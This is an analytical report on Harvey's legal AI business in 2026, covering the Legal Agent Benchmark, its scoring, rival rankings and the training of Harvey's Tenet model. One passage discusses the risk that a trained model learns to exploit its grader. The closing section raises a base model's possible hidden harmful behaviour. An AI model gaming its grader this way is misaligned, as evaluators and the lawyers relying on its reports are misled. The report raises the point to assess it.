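Harvey also competed with Legora, a Stockholm company with much the same business. Founded in 2023 and led by Max Junestrand, Legora sells agents for legal research, due diligence, contract review and drafting. Like Harvey, it uses models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. By August, its more than 1,000 customers in about 50 markets included Barclays and the law firms White & Case and Linklaters.

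In March 2026, the same month as Harvey's round, Legora raised $550 million at a valuation of $5.55 billion in a round led by the investment firm Accel. In April it increased the round to about $600 million and the valuation to $5.6 billion. According to Stanciuc's *Legora is reportedly chasing a $10bn valuation* (2026), the investors who joined in April included the venture arms of Nvidia and Salesforce.

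Legora was smaller than Harvey but growing faster in percentage terms. Its ARR was $3 million at the end of 2024, about $50 million a year later and more than $100 million by around April 2026. At that point investors valued it at up to $56 per dollar of ARR, similar to Harvey's valuation of about $53 per dollar in December.

Legora's growth is evidence against the idea that lawyers will simply use a general model, because its customers, like Harvey's, were paying for software built around one. But it also shows how quickly a newcomer could build a business like Harvey's. Legora started after Harvey had early access to GPT-4 and a trial at Allen & Overy, and it still reached $100 million in annual recurring revenue and won customers among the largest law firms.

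Legora was also expanding in the United States, Harvey's home market, and its staff had grown from about 40 to 400 in a year. Roberts and Wilkins expect two or three serious companies to lead the market. That would leave room for Harvey, but law firms could then use rival offers to negotiate lower prices.

In August Stanciuc reported that Legora was seeking funding at a valuation of more than $10 billion, nearly twice what investors had agreed to in April. Legora would raise its next round in October, a month after Harvey's.

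## May to July 2026: a test of how well agents do legal work

Harvey's and Legora's sales are evidence that lawyers will pay for agents, but not that the agents do the work well. The Crestview contract review comes from the Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), a public test of that work, which Harvey released on 6 May 2026. Earlier legal tests mostly consisted of single questions about a contract or a case, whereas LAB consists of whole assignments, a difference LawNext (2026) stressed in its report on the release.

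### How a task works

Each task, like the Crestview review, starts with a partner's request. These requests average 50 words and name the document the partner wants without explaining how to prepare it. The request in the public version of the change-of-control task has only 24 words and ends with the instruction to "prepare a comprehensive deal team report". It is one of the examples in *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, a set of results from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models.

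The agent also gets a folder of the fictional client's files. It can open and search them, run code, and write Word, Excel and PowerPoint documents. It can't use the internet, so everything it needs must be in the folder. When it finishes, it saves its work for review.

A model then grades the work against a rubric, a list of pass-or-fail criteria that experts wrote for the task. In Harvey's original version, the model checks the document against one criterion at a time.

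The Crestview rubric has 57 criteria on nine legal issues that Grupen and colleagues planted in the documents. Each issue has four to nine criteria, covering the facts, the severity of the risk, the money at stake and the recommended action. An easy criterion requires the report to identify the licence that loses its exclusivity. Harder ones require a total of the financial exposure across all the contracts, and a single timeline for getting the necessary consents and waivers.

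The first release had 1,250 tasks in 24 practice areas and more than 75,000 criteria, or about 60 per task. Its designers broke real client matters into jobs that an associate would typically get. They used software to generate documents and scenarios, which let them produce many more tasks. In June they added 500 tasks on negotiating contracts, as Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra explain in *Extending Harvey’s Legal Agent Bench to In-House Contracting* (2026).

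The judge's decisions can be turned into a score in two ways. The criteria pass rate is the average share of criteria that a model's work meets. The all-pass rate, Harvey's main score, is the share of tasks on which the work meets every criterion. Harvey argues that a report covering eight of ten risks isn't 80% useful, because a missing risk could change the price or force the lawyers to redo the analysis.

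That is a good argument for counting a missed contract as a failure. But some criteria concern formatting, and under all-pass grading an agent also fails for a formatting mistake that a partner could correct in a minute.

### Why 95% of the criteria can mean few finished tasks

Suppose a task has 50 criteria and a model has a 95% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. Its chance of meeting all 50 is 0.95^50, or 7.7%. At 97% per criterion the chance rises to 21.8%, and at 99% to 60.5%. Cutting the error rate per criterion from 5% to 1% therefore makes the model almost eight times as likely to complete the task.

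Real criteria aren't independent. An agent that never opens a licence will probably fail every criterion about that licence. In the extreme case, an agent would meet either all the criteria on an issue or none of them, so the Crestview task would in effect have nine criteria instead of 57. With a 95% chance of meeting each one, an agent would meet all nine 63% of the time, compared with 5.4% for 57 independent criteria.

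Differences in difficulty between tasks have a similar effect. A model that meets every criterion on half its tasks and 90% of the criteria on each of the rest has a criteria pass rate of 95% but an all-pass rate of 50%.

Actual results suggest that errors do tend to fall in the same tasks. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), another outside company's version of the test, reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon meets 96.3% of the criteria. If each task had 60 criteria and errors were independent, the model's all-pass rate would be about 10%, but its actual rate is 27.1%.

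More of the reports are completely right than the simple calculation predicts, which is good news for a lawyer checking the work. But a report with one mistake is more likely to contain others, so a lawyer who finds one should keep looking.

The judge's mistakes multiply in the same way. If the judge wrongly failed 1% of criteria at random, a perfect report with 50 criteria would pass only 60.5% of the time. A faulty criterion is worse, because no report can pass a task that contains one.

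Vals AI says Harvey found and removed 17 unsolvable criteria from its 120 hold-out tasks, which it uses only for testing. If each of the 17 was in a different task, even a perfect model couldn't have scored more than 86% before the correction. The unsolvable criteria may have lowered the first scores a little, but they don't explain why those scores were below 10%.

### Scores from May to November

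On 26 May, *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reported the first scores on hold-out tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest all-pass rate, at 7.1%, followed by its Sonnet 4.6 at 5.4%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 2.1% and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.8%. Opus 4.7 took about 22 minutes and cost $50.90 per task.

Agents that checked a draft and then revised it had all-pass rates 1.5 points higher on average, and those that never went back to the draft scored 1.2 points lower. These differences are large when the best score is 7.1%, but they are only correlations, and stronger models may simply be more likely to check their work.

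Harvey also divided the tasks into three groups of practice areas and found a different leader in each. It concluded that law firms need several models, which favors Harvey because its software combines them. The evidence for this conclusion is thin. If Harvey used the same 120 hold-out tasks that outside evaluators later received, each group had 40 tasks, and a model scoring 7% would have completed about three of them, so one or two tasks could have decided which model led.

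Scores rose quickly over the summer. Harvey (2026) reported 10.4% for Opus 4.8 two days after the first results, and Harvey's July announcement (2026) reported 11.7% for Opus 5. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) reported the first outside results, in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked first with 14.2%. Thirteen of the 28 models compared didn't complete a single task.

By 19 November, Gemini 4 Argon led Vals AI's ranking with 27.1%, costing $10.55 per task. Muse Ember and Muse Spark Open followed with 25.0% each. The test has only 120 tasks, so a score near 27% has a standard error of about four points, and a different set of tasks could easily change the order of the leading models.

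Artificial Analysis' November ranking is very different from Vals AI's. OpenAI's Astra for Law came first with 20.8%, ahead of the company's general model, GPT-6.2 Astra, with 15.0%. GPT-6.2 Astra was twelfth on Vals AI's ranking. The table compares six general models that appear in both rankings, using the highest score Artificial Analysis gives for each.

| Model | All-pass rate, Vals AI | All-pass rate, Artificial Analysis | Serious hallucinations per task, Artificial Analysis |
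|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder | 23.8% | 10.0% | 0.89 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 23.3% | 13.1% | 0.62 |
| Qwen 4 Max | 21.3% | 9.4% | 0.36 |
| Grok 4.7 | 18.3% | 9.4% | 0.74 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 16.3% | 15.0% | 0.06 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5.0% | 7.2% | 0.75 |

Much of the difference is probably because Artificial Analysis checks each report for hallucinations (statements that the documents don't support). A report scores zero if it contains one that would mislead a reader on an important point, even if it meets every criterion in the rubric. GPT-6.2 Astra loses little from this rule because it makes such an error in about one task in seventeen, while Muse Wonder makes nearly one per task.

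Artificial Analysis added the hallucination check after Harvey's studies with legal professionals found that hallucinations strongly affected which reports they preferred. Most of the rubric examples Harvey gives concern what a report should contain, so under Harvey's original scoring, a report could include all the right points along with several invented ones and still pass. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of the criteria, the highest share among Artificial Analysis' fifteen leading entries, but it averaged 1.68 serious hallucinations per task, and its final score was 8.9%.

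### How much the setup matters

The two companies also use different harnesses and judges. Vals AI runs Harvey's harness with some repairs. It averages the verdicts of GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a report that only one of them passes counts as half a completed task. Artificial Analysis uses three newer judges from three companies.

At its July launch, Artificial Analysis also used its own harness and left out Harvey's scripts for producing Word and PowerPoint files. It required the agent to save its work under the exact file name in the instructions, whereas Harvey's version accepts a near match. A good report with a slightly wrong name could pass Harvey's version and fail Artificial Analysis's.

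Results for older models show how large these effects can be. Fireworks AI, a company that trains and runs models, tested Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on 100 LAB tasks. Opus 4.7 completed 14, twice the rate in Harvey's results, and GPT-5.5 completed 11, compared with 2.1% in Harvey's results. Fireworks AI estimated that Opus 4.7 cost about $9.54 per task, less than a fifth of Harvey's figure. The two sets of tasks were not the same, so easier tasks may explain some of the difference, but a new harness alone can have an effect this large.

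Harvey's *Post-Training Open Legal Agents With Baseten Research* describes one such harness. Long tasks are difficult for agents because a model can hold only a limited amount of text at once. With this harness, the agent reads documents in full, one at a time. After every few documents, it writes a memo with the facts it has found, its open questions and its provisional conclusions. The memo replaces the earlier conversation, which frees space for more documents.

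This raised criteria pass rates by only 5 to 7 points without any change to the models, but the all-pass rate rose 2.6-fold for Sonnet 4.6 and 3.7-fold for GPT-5.5. As the earlier arithmetic suggests, a small improvement per criterion can produce many more completed tasks.

An extra procedure can also lower a model's score. The Stanford students who wrote a fixed-order harness for a small model also tried it on GPT-5.5, and the larger model's criteria pass rate fell from 85.5% to 75.6%. A LAB score therefore describes a model in one harness, with one set of judges. A law firm choosing software would learn more from a test of the complete product.

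### Training models on the test

Harvey also designed LAB as a source of training tasks. Unlike law firms' files, the tasks contain no real client's secrets. Harvey hoped that open-weight models trained on them would cost less than the leading general models. Firms could also run these models in their own secure cloud environments.

The work with Baseten, a company that runs AI models for others, included a small experiment with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the behaviour in its better attempts more likely. After training, a small version of Alibaba's Qwen model passed 63.0% of the criteria on tasks held out of training, up from 42.5%. It also began to read documents in full and made 67% fewer keyword searches.

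Harvey and Baseten then trained a larger Qwen model to use the memo-writing harness. Teacher models worked through the tasks with access to the rubric until they produced a report that passed. The Qwen model learned from these successful attempts without seeing the rubric. Harvey says this brought its performance into the range of the leading closed models.

ZenML's *Rapid Post-Training of Open-Weight Models for Legal AI Applications* (2026) reports that the company Trajectory trained Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3 Ultra in less than 24 hours. The model's all-pass rate rose from zero to 5.8%, between Sonnet 4.6 at 4.2% and Opus 4.6 at 6.6%. Harvey's own results had those two Claude models in the opposite order, so Nemotron's place between them means little. The rise in its criteria pass rate from 52% to 83% is much stronger evidence that it improved.

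Fireworks AI trained Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 to imitate its own successful rollouts. The model then completed 15 of 100 tasks, up from 11, at almost the same cost. With so few tasks, a gain of four could be due to chance. A separate attempt with reinforcement learning raised the criteria pass rate from 86.3% to 88.6%. But after 43 of the 46 steps, the model had only matched its untrained version, and most of the gain came in the next step. Fireworks AI gives no all-pass rate for this attempt.

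Applied Compute's *Training a State-of-the-Art Legal Agent with Harvey* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised the all-pass rate of GLM-5.1, an open-weight model, from 5.9% to 12.6% on 180 held-out tasks. In the same harness, only Opus 4.8 had a higher all-pass rate than the trained model, and no model had a higher criteria pass rate.

| Model | Training partner | Criteria pass rate | All-pass rate | Running cost |
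|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Trajectory | 52% to 83% | 0% to 5.8% | At least 10 times below leading closed models |
| Kimi K2.6, trained by imitation | Fireworks AI | 86.3% to 87.6% | 11% to 15% | $0.75 to $0.84 per task |
| GLM-5.1 | Applied Compute | 85.3% to 91.3% | 5.9% to 12.6% | Not given |

The rows come from tests with different tasks, harnesses and judges, so comparing them doesn't show which method worked best. Untrained GLM-5.1 completed 12% of Fireworks AI's tasks but 5.9% of Applied Compute's, a gap nearly as large as the gain from training.

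Harvey's *Training a Legal Agent With Applied Compute* gives some idea of what GLM-5.1 learned. The model's work met 243 more criteria because it became more exact, for example by no longer rounding 1.9 to 2 in a calculation. It met another 185 because the model used its tools properly and always saved a finished document, and a further 70 because it made things up less. Being more exact and making less up would help any lawyer, but saving a file is a basic computer skill, and a better harness might have fixed that without training.

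GLM-5.1 also learned to open fewer files and read them more selectively, while the small Qwen model had learned to read more. The best approach may depend on how the model behaved before training, or on how many of the files are irrelevant. Harvey says keyword searches can work as well as reading documents in full when the documents follow a fixed form, as they might within a single firm.

Fireworks AI got a larger improvement without any training by letting GLM-5.1 call Opus 4.7 for advice, which it did less than once per task on average. Together, the two models completed 18 of 100 tasks for $368. GLM-5.1 alone completed 12 for $121, and Opus 4.7 alone completed 14 for $954.

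The companies that ran these trials sell training or computing services, and their cost figures mostly exclude training costs. General models have also become much cheaper since then. In November, Muse Ember completed 25.0% of Vals AI's tasks at 12 cents each, about a seventh of what the trained Kimi K2.6 cost to run. Low cost alone is therefore a weak reason for Harvey to train its own model.

### Harvey wrote the test it trains for

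Harvey benefits when general models do badly on LAB, because this supports its claim that lawyers need more than general models. It also benefits when its own models do well. Tenet completed almost twice as many held-out tasks as the untrained Kimi K3, according to Fireworks AI. Harvey says Tenet's training environments share the structure of LAB tasks.

Hold-out tasks guard against the simplest form of this problem, in which a model memorises the answers. But Harvey wrote these tasks too, and designed them to resemble the public ones. A model trained on LAB can learn to give every risk a severity rating and a dollar figure because rubrics of this kind give points for both. These are often good habits for a lawyer, but they may help less on a real deal, where nobody has planted the issues or decided in advance how many there are.

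Real deals can also be much larger than LAB tasks. Nine out of ten tasks have fewer than about 100,000 tokens of source documents, or roughly 70,000 words. Harvey's Vault can hold far more, so an agent that can read everything in a LAB folder might not be able to read everything in Vault.

Another risk is that a model learns to get higher scores from its grader without doing better work. Applied Compute chose GPT-5 Mini as a cheap grader for GLM-5.1's training, then used it for the final scores as well. Before doing so, it had two leading models grade a sample of work. The two agreed on more than 95% of the criteria, and GPT-5 Mini matched more than 97% of those shared verdicts.

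This shows that GPT-5 Mini usually agrees with stronger models, but the check left out the criteria they disagreed on, which may be the hardest to judge. At 5%, that would be almost three criteria per task, enough to decide whether many reports pass. The sample also came from other models, so it can't show whether GLM-5.1 later learned to exploit the grader's weaknesses. Having lawyers grade some of the trained model's reports would be a better check.

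Outside evaluators solve some of these problems by running many companies' models under the same conditions and using judges that Harvey's training partners didn't train against. They also find mistakes. For example, Vals AI discovered that Harvey's software had been preventing the judges from seeing tracked changes in Word files, which matters when the task is to mark up a contract. Harvey's public code now includes Vals AI's correction.

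They are not fully independent of Harvey, however. Both use Harvey's tasks and rubrics, Vals AI uses Harvey's grading method, and Artificial Analysis developed the hallucination check with Harvey. Harvey also wrote the private tasks, so outsiders have to trust that it keeps the tasks out of its own training.

Neither ranking includes a score for human lawyers, so it is hard to say how bad 27% is. A careful associate might also miss at least one of 60 criteria on most tasks, especially if some concern formatting or the exact wording of a recommendation. A law firm could test this by giving its associates some of the public tasks and having the same judges grade their work, though a single task may take a person many hours.

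## August 2026: Tenet, Harvey's first model of its own

Harvey introduced Tenet on 20 August 2026, after testing other open-weight models in the spring and summer. It built Tenet with Fireworks AI from Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI had launched in July. Harvey had Tenet's weights, so no supplier could switch the model off, whereas its abandoned case law model had depended on OpenAI.

Harvey called Tenet a research preview and said it still had to bring this work "from research to production". Customers' everyday work still needed other companies' models, so The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here* was premature in reporting that Harvey had "stopped renting" what its business depends on.

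### Why Harvey trained a model again

Harvey processes 13 trillion tokens a month and buys all of them from other companies, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (*叛变！OpenAI亲儿子竟然选了Kimi K3*, 2026). In Vals AI's November runs of LAB, GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $1.40 per million tokens. At that price, Harvey's tokens would cost about $18 million a month. Harvey probably pays less, because simple questions can go to cheaper models and large customers get discounts, but the bill must still be one of its main expenses.

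The money also goes to companies that now sell directly to lawyers. Pereyra calls them future competitors, 新智元 reports. Even if Harvey kept using their models for most work, having its own model would help it negotiate prices.

The Next Web's description of the change as turning a variable cost into a fixed one is only partly right, because Harvey still pays for computing time whenever Tenet runs. SiliconANGLE argues more carefully that running models usually costs far more than training them, so a model that is cheaper to run could raise Harvey's profit margins even after the expense of making it.

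### The training tasks and the reward

Harvey trained Tenet on about 1,750 task environments with the same structure as LAB tasks. The material combined public legal data, software-generated documents and work by human experts. Lawyers at Harvey and at outside firms, including the data companies Mercor and Snorkel AI, invented disputes and case files and graded models' reasoning about them.

At each training step, the model attempted eight tasks eight times each, for a total of 64 attempts, or rollouts. Some rollouts ran to more than 1,000 turns, each a round of the model acting and reading the result. A training epoch had 150 steps, or 9,600 rollouts. Harvey reports more than 10,000, so it may have discarded some. At eight tasks a step, an epoch would cover at most 1,200 of the 1,750 tasks. Harvey doesn't say how many epochs it ran.

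Another Moonshot model, Kimi K2.6, graded the finished work against the rubric. The reward had three parts:

- the share of rubric criteria that the work met
- a count of the underlying legal issues that it solved
- a bonus if it met every criterion

Counting whole issues presumably discourages the model from earning credit for easy criteria while getting the main problem wrong. The bonus pushes it towards a high all-pass rate. Harvey also gave a small advantage to shorter documents and favoured rollouts that used fewer tokens for equally good work.

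Harvey hasn't published the weight of each part. For illustration, suppose the share of criteria counts for 0.6, the share of issues for 0.3 and the bonus for 0.1. One task has 50 criteria and ten legal issues, and the eight rollouts turn out as follows.

| Rollout | Criteria met | Issues solved | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 10 | 1.000 | +1.76 |
| B | 48 | 9 | 0.846 | +0.62 |
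| C | 48 | 8 | 0.816 | +0.40 |
| D | 47 | 8 | 0.804 | +0.31 |
| E | 45 | 7 | 0.750 | −0.09 |
| F | 45 | 6 | 0.720 | −0.32 |
| G | 42 | 5 | 0.654 | −0.80 |
| H | 35 | 3 | 0.510 | −1.87 |

The last column comes from the training method, group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), which researchers at Alibaba introduced. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, define the advantage of rollout i in a group of G as:

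Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Here r is the reward and std is the standard deviation. In the example, the mean reward is 0.7625 and the standard deviation is 0.135, so rollout A gets (1.000 − 0.7625) / 0.135 = 1.76. Training makes the choices in rollouts A to D more likely and those in E to H less likely. Rollout E's choices become less likely even though it met 90% of the criteria, because most other attempts were better.

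With the bonus, the perfect report gets almost three times as much weight as one that missed two criteria. Without it, A's advantage would be 1.30 and B's 0.83.

Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies grading errors when rollouts have nearly equal scores. If all eight reports were equally good and the judge wrongly passed one extra criterion in one of them, that report's advantage would be 2.65, higher than the perfect report's in the table. The model would then learn mainly from a grading mistake. Harvey therefore had the judge grade nearly tied groups again.

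### How GSPO limits each change

Harvey kept generating new rollouts while it updated the model, so some came from a slightly older version than the one in training. Harvey capped how old they could be. GSPO also compares the two versions through a weight for each rollout:

sᵢ = (π_new(yᵢ | x) / π_old(yᵢ | x))^(1/|yᵢ|)

In this formula, x is the task, yᵢ is the text the model wrote in the rollout, and |yᵢ| is its length in tokens. The two π terms are the probabilities that the new and old versions of the model would write that text. The exponent turns the ratio into an average per token.

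If rollout A has 100,000 tokens and the updated model's log-probability for each is 0.0002 higher on average, the probability of the whole text rises by a factor of e^20, or about 485 million. Without the exponent, this rollout would overwhelm all the others. The exponent reduces the weight to e^0.0002, or about 1.0002, so rollout A enters the update with 1.0002 × 1.76, or about 1.76.

If the weight moves too far from 1, GSPO stops the rollout from pushing the model any further in that direction. Zheng and colleagues set the upper limit at 1.0004 for good rollouts and the lower limit at 0.9997 for bad ones in their experiments. An average rise of 0.0005 per token would have put rollout A over the upper limit. Harvey doesn't give its own limits.

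An older method, GRPO, applies a separate weight to each token. That works badly for models like K3, which contain many smaller networks called experts and use only some of them for each token. According to NVIDIA, K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token. A small update can send the same token to different experts and change its probability sharply. In one Alibaba model, about 10% of the active experts changed after a single update. Averaging over the whole text gives a much steadier weight.

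Zheng and colleagues say GSPO makes it unnecessary to record which experts handled each token and reuse them in training. Harvey did this anyway, and also excluded individual tokens whose probability had changed too much. Its rollouts were long and expensive, and it apparently didn't want to rely only on the average change across tokens.

Later research gives some support to that caution. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that an average can hide large changes in the middle of a long rollout, and that dropping a rollout because of its average wastes many usable tokens. Both problems matter more for an agent that works through a data room than for a model that answers one maths question.

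The weight may have little effect. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) describes training a model on mathematics with and without it, and the two learning curves mostly overlapped. The limits on each change seem to provide most of the benefit. Harvey says the weight made training stable and efficient, but doesn't report a run without it.

### A small add-on to a large model

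Harvey froze all of K3's 2.8 trillion parameters and trained an add-on called a low-rank adapter, or LoRA. A model stores most of what it has learned in large tables of numbers. For each table W, the adapter has two much thinner tables, B and A, and the model uses W + BA instead of W.

In a rank-64 adapter like Harvey's, the thin tables are 64 numbers wide. If W had 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it would contain 16 million numbers. B and A would contain 256,000 each, which together is 3.2% of the size of W. The adapter can adjust every row and column of W, but only in 64 independent ways.

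The main benefit is lower memory use. Harvey's optimiser, AdamW, keeps two running averages for every number it trains. If Harvey had trained all of K3, these averages alone would have taken about 22 terabytes at normal precision, over half the memory of the 150 chips it used. The chips also had to hold the model and run the agents.

Harvey put adapters on every part of the network that processes text, including all the experts. Training could therefore change K3's behaviour more than it could have with adapters on only a few layers. But an adapter works only with the model it was trained with, so Harvey can't move Tenet's adapters to a newer base model.

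### The results

Fireworks AI gives these figures for K3 before and after training.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Tenet | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAB, all-pass rate | 10.8% | 19.7% | +8.9 points |
| LAB Contracts, all-pass rate | 9.3% | 11.3% | +2.0 points |
| APEX Agents, corporate law | 58.8% | 74.0% | +15.2 points |
| Redline Bench | 49.3% | 55.5% | +6.2 points |
| Running cost per LAB task | $5.62 | $5.92 | +$0.30 |

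Harvey says Tenet came second on LAB and first on LAB Contracts. It had never seen APEX Agents or Redline Bench in training.

On LAB's 120 hold-out tasks, the number completed rose from about 13 to about 24, a gain of 8.9 percentage points. If the two results were independent, the difference would have a standard error of 4.6 points, and chance alone would produce a gap of at least 8.9 points about one time in twenty. Both models attempted the same tasks, which should make the comparison somewhat more reliable. The gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

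Some of the gain may not come from training. Harvey ran its own test of Tenet, with an added tool for declaring a task finished, and compared the result with a K3 score that Vals AI had measured without the tool. Vals AI later added such a tool, made several other repairs and removed the unsolvable criteria. Untrained K3 then scored 12.9%. Tenet isn't in the revised ranking, and its score might have risen as well.

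K3 scored much higher on another version of the test. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 for Legal Work* (2026) reports that, without Harvey's training, the model completed 26.7% of tasks in Artificial Analysis's first version of LAB, the best result there. Moonshot has an interest in advertising this, but Artificial Analysis ran the test. The different harness and judge raised K3's score by 16 points, almost twice as much as Harvey's training did. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, may have been more lenient, but Claude Fable 5 scored only 14.2% with it. Harvey gives no score for Tenet in that version, so it's unclear whether training would still have helped there.

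Tenet placed first on LAB Contracts by completing between five and six of the 50 hold-out tasks. Its gain of about two points equals one task, which is too small to mean much because the standard error of the difference is about six points. Harvey also ran every model in this comparison, because no outside ranking existed yet.

APEX Agents, a test from Mercor, gives an agent professional tasks in a simulated workplace. Tenet's 15.2-point lead over K3 on this test reflects both additional training and a different harness. K3 scored 58.8% in Mercor's standard harness, which gives the agent access to files through a set of structured tools. Harvey let Tenet work on the files directly from a command line. K3 without the additional training scored 67.5% in Harvey's harness, so 8.7 points of the lead came from the harness and 6.5, or 43%, from training.

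Harvey disclosed this in an appendix. It kept Mercor's published scores as the main comparison because its own harness had mixed effects on other models, raising Fable 5's score by 7.7 and lowering GPT-5.6 Sol's by 4.2. But that comparison gave Tenet the benefit of a harness that would also have helped Fable 5. Mercor also helped build Tenet's training data, so Tenet may have learned what Mercor's experts look for even without seeing the test.

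Redline Bench is better evidence that the training works outside LAB. It is a benchmark from another company, Crosby, in which models negotiate a contract over several rounds by marking up the document. Harvey tested Tenet with Crosby's standard harness and grading. Tenet gained 6.2 points, close to the 6.5 that training added on APEX Agents, which makes both figures more believable.

Harvey found little change on tests of legal knowledge. On the hard questions in Scale AI's PRBench, for example, the score rose from 36.0% to 36.8%, a difference that Harvey says isn't statistically significant. Tenet seems to have learned to do legal work more carefully, with more detail and better citations, rather than to know more law.

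### What a completed task costs

Dividing the cost per task by the all-pass rate gives the cost of one fully correct piece of work. That is about $52 for K3 ($5.62 / 0.108) and about $30 for Tenet ($5.92 / 0.197), or 42% less.

Benzinga's *David Sacks Says Restricting Open Models Won’t Stop China* (2026) reports Harvey's claim that Tenet costs less than a quarter as much as leading models. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a cost of about $18.90 per task for Fable 5. Tenet's $5.92 per task is 31% of that. Per completed task, Tenet cost $30, or 23% of Fable 5's cost of about $133. Harvey's claim therefore holds against Fable 5 only when cost is measured per completed task, and the two models' figures come from different versions of the test.

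About one in five reports meets all the criteria, and a lawyer at the firm has to check all five to find it. That checking costs much more than $30, so a higher all-pass rate is worth more to the firm than cheaper computing.

Tenet's cost advantage also shrank quickly. In Vals AI's November ranking, untrained K3 cost $32 per completed task, almost the same as Tenet's cost in August. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, cost less than $6. The test had changed since August, but that is unlikely to explain a fivefold difference.

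### Three more specialised models

Harvey and its partners also trained models for three narrower jobs. Tenet can send parts of a task to these models. Two of the jobs have their own extensions of LAB, with far more documents than the original tasks.

LAB Diligence tests how well AI systems review a target company's documents before a merger. A task can include up to 80 million tokens of documents, or more than 50 million words, which is more than any model can hold at once. None of the general models or coding agents that Harvey tried met more than 43.8% of the criteria.

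Harvey and Baseten used a harness in which a lead agent searches the data room with code and hands parts of it to other agents. With GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, this harness scored 46.1%. Training GLM-5.2 on its own most thorough attempts raised the score to 60.1%, mostly because it learned to delegate more of the reading. The harness stayed the same, so this gain is more clearly due to training than Tenet's gain on APEX Agents. But the memos still failed about two in five criteria, far too many for a buyer to rely on them.

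The second model, also GLM-5.2, fills in review tables, where lawyers ask the same questions about each of up to 10,000 documents. Applied Compute trained it inside the software that customers use. Its answers scored 3.6 points higher than those of the strongest other models, and its citations 12.1 points higher, at about a tenth of the cost per table cell. It learned to leave a cell empty when a question didn't apply, and to cite only the passage that supported its answer, which makes the answer faster for lawyers to check.

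A company called Engram trained a small Qwen model for the third job, searching a firm's past work. The model processed about 100 million tokens of invented client files, wrote a million tokens of notes and stored some of the content in its weights. The share of criteria it met rose by more than 15%, and it used 58% fewer tokens on the tasks it completed. Harvey says it was competitive with leading models at a tenth of the cost per query.

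This third model could be the most valuable to a law firm, because general models don't know what the firm has done before. It would also be the hardest to use safely. A document system can block lawyers from opening a file behind an ethical wall, but once a model has been trained on that file, nobody can easily hide its contents from those lawyers. A firm might need separate models for separate groups of clients, which would remove some of the savings. Harvey's experiment avoided the problem by using invented files.

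### The computing bill

Harvey says it trained Tenet on about 150 Nvidia B300 chips over two months. Sixty days of continuous use would be about 216,000 chip-hours. *B300 Rental Cost in 2026* (Narahari, 2026) gives a median market price of $8.31 an hour for August. At that price, renting the chips would cost about $1.8 million.

In October, Thunder Compute (2026) found list prices from $7.10 an hour at Modal to $17.80 at Amazon's cloud service. At those rates, the same training would have cost between $1.5 million and $3.8 million. Harvey probably paid towards the lower end, since it worked with Fireworks AI and rented many chips for a long time.

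The two months are hard to reconcile with K3's release dates. Moonshot launched K3 on its own platform on 16 July, and people could download the weights by 27 July, only 24 days before Harvey presented Tenet. Harvey may have had the weights early, or it may be including practice runs on other models in the two months. If Harvey used the chips on K3 for only those 24 days, that part of the work would have cost about $0.7 million.

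These figures all exclude the lawyers who wrote and corrected the tasks, the researchers' pay and the three specialised models. The lawyers may well have cost more than the chips. If, hypothetically, each of the 1,750 tasks took 20 hours of expert time at $100 an hour, that would add $3.5 million.

Even so, Harvey could recover Tenet's computing costs quickly if it used the model. If Harvey spends $18 million a month on outside models, moving a tenth of that work to a model that costs half as much would save $0.9 million a month, enough to cover $1.8 million in computing costs in two months. It is harder to predict whether customers would accept the change.

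### A Chinese model for privileged work

Harvey built Tenet on a model from Moonshot, a Beijing-based company. The choice attracted attention because lawyers are careful about which companies handle privileged material, meaning confidential communications with clients that are legally protected from disclosure. Moonshot also competes with OpenAI, Harvey's first investor, which drew further attention.

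Harvey, rather than its customers, chose to use Chinese AI for Tenet. The model was only a research preview, so few if any law firms had yet had to decide whether to use it on a client's files. Semafor's *Momentum builds for Chinese models* (2026) nonetheless took the announcement as a sign that even American lawyers were now comfortable with Chinese AI.

#### Where the data goes

The most obvious fear is that client documents could end up in China. That could happen if Harvey sent them to Moonshot's own service, but a downloaded model can run without connecting to the company that made it. Mayank Upadhyay, head of security at the data company Snowflake, told Semafor that his company had reduced this concern by hosting Chinese models itself and adding guardrails.

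Harvey trained Tenet with Fireworks AI, an American company whose platform can also run the finished model for customers. Harvey hasn't said where it would run Tenet in its product. A law firm would need to know the location, just as it would for an American model.

A firm could also run the model itself. Analysts cited by Outlook Business expect few users to do so, because a model with 2.8 trillion parameters needs so much computing power. K3's 1.56 terabytes of weights would fit on a server with eight B300 chips, which would cost about $48,000 a month to rent at Narahari's price. A small firm couldn't afford that. A very large one could, though it might need several servers for all its lawyers.

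Harvey says it used no customer data in any of this training. If so, a client's secrets can't leak through Tenet's weights. The statement doesn't cover where documents would go when customers use the model.

#### What the model might do

Running a model on American servers doesn't change how it behaves. Its original training could have left it with political biases or with harmful behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances, and nobody can rule this out by inspecting its trillions of parameters. Upadhyay dismisses the worry about bias because his customers use the models for "fairly objective" data processing. That describes making a table of contract dates, but it might not describe writing a memo on Chinese export controls or a dispute with a Chinese state company.

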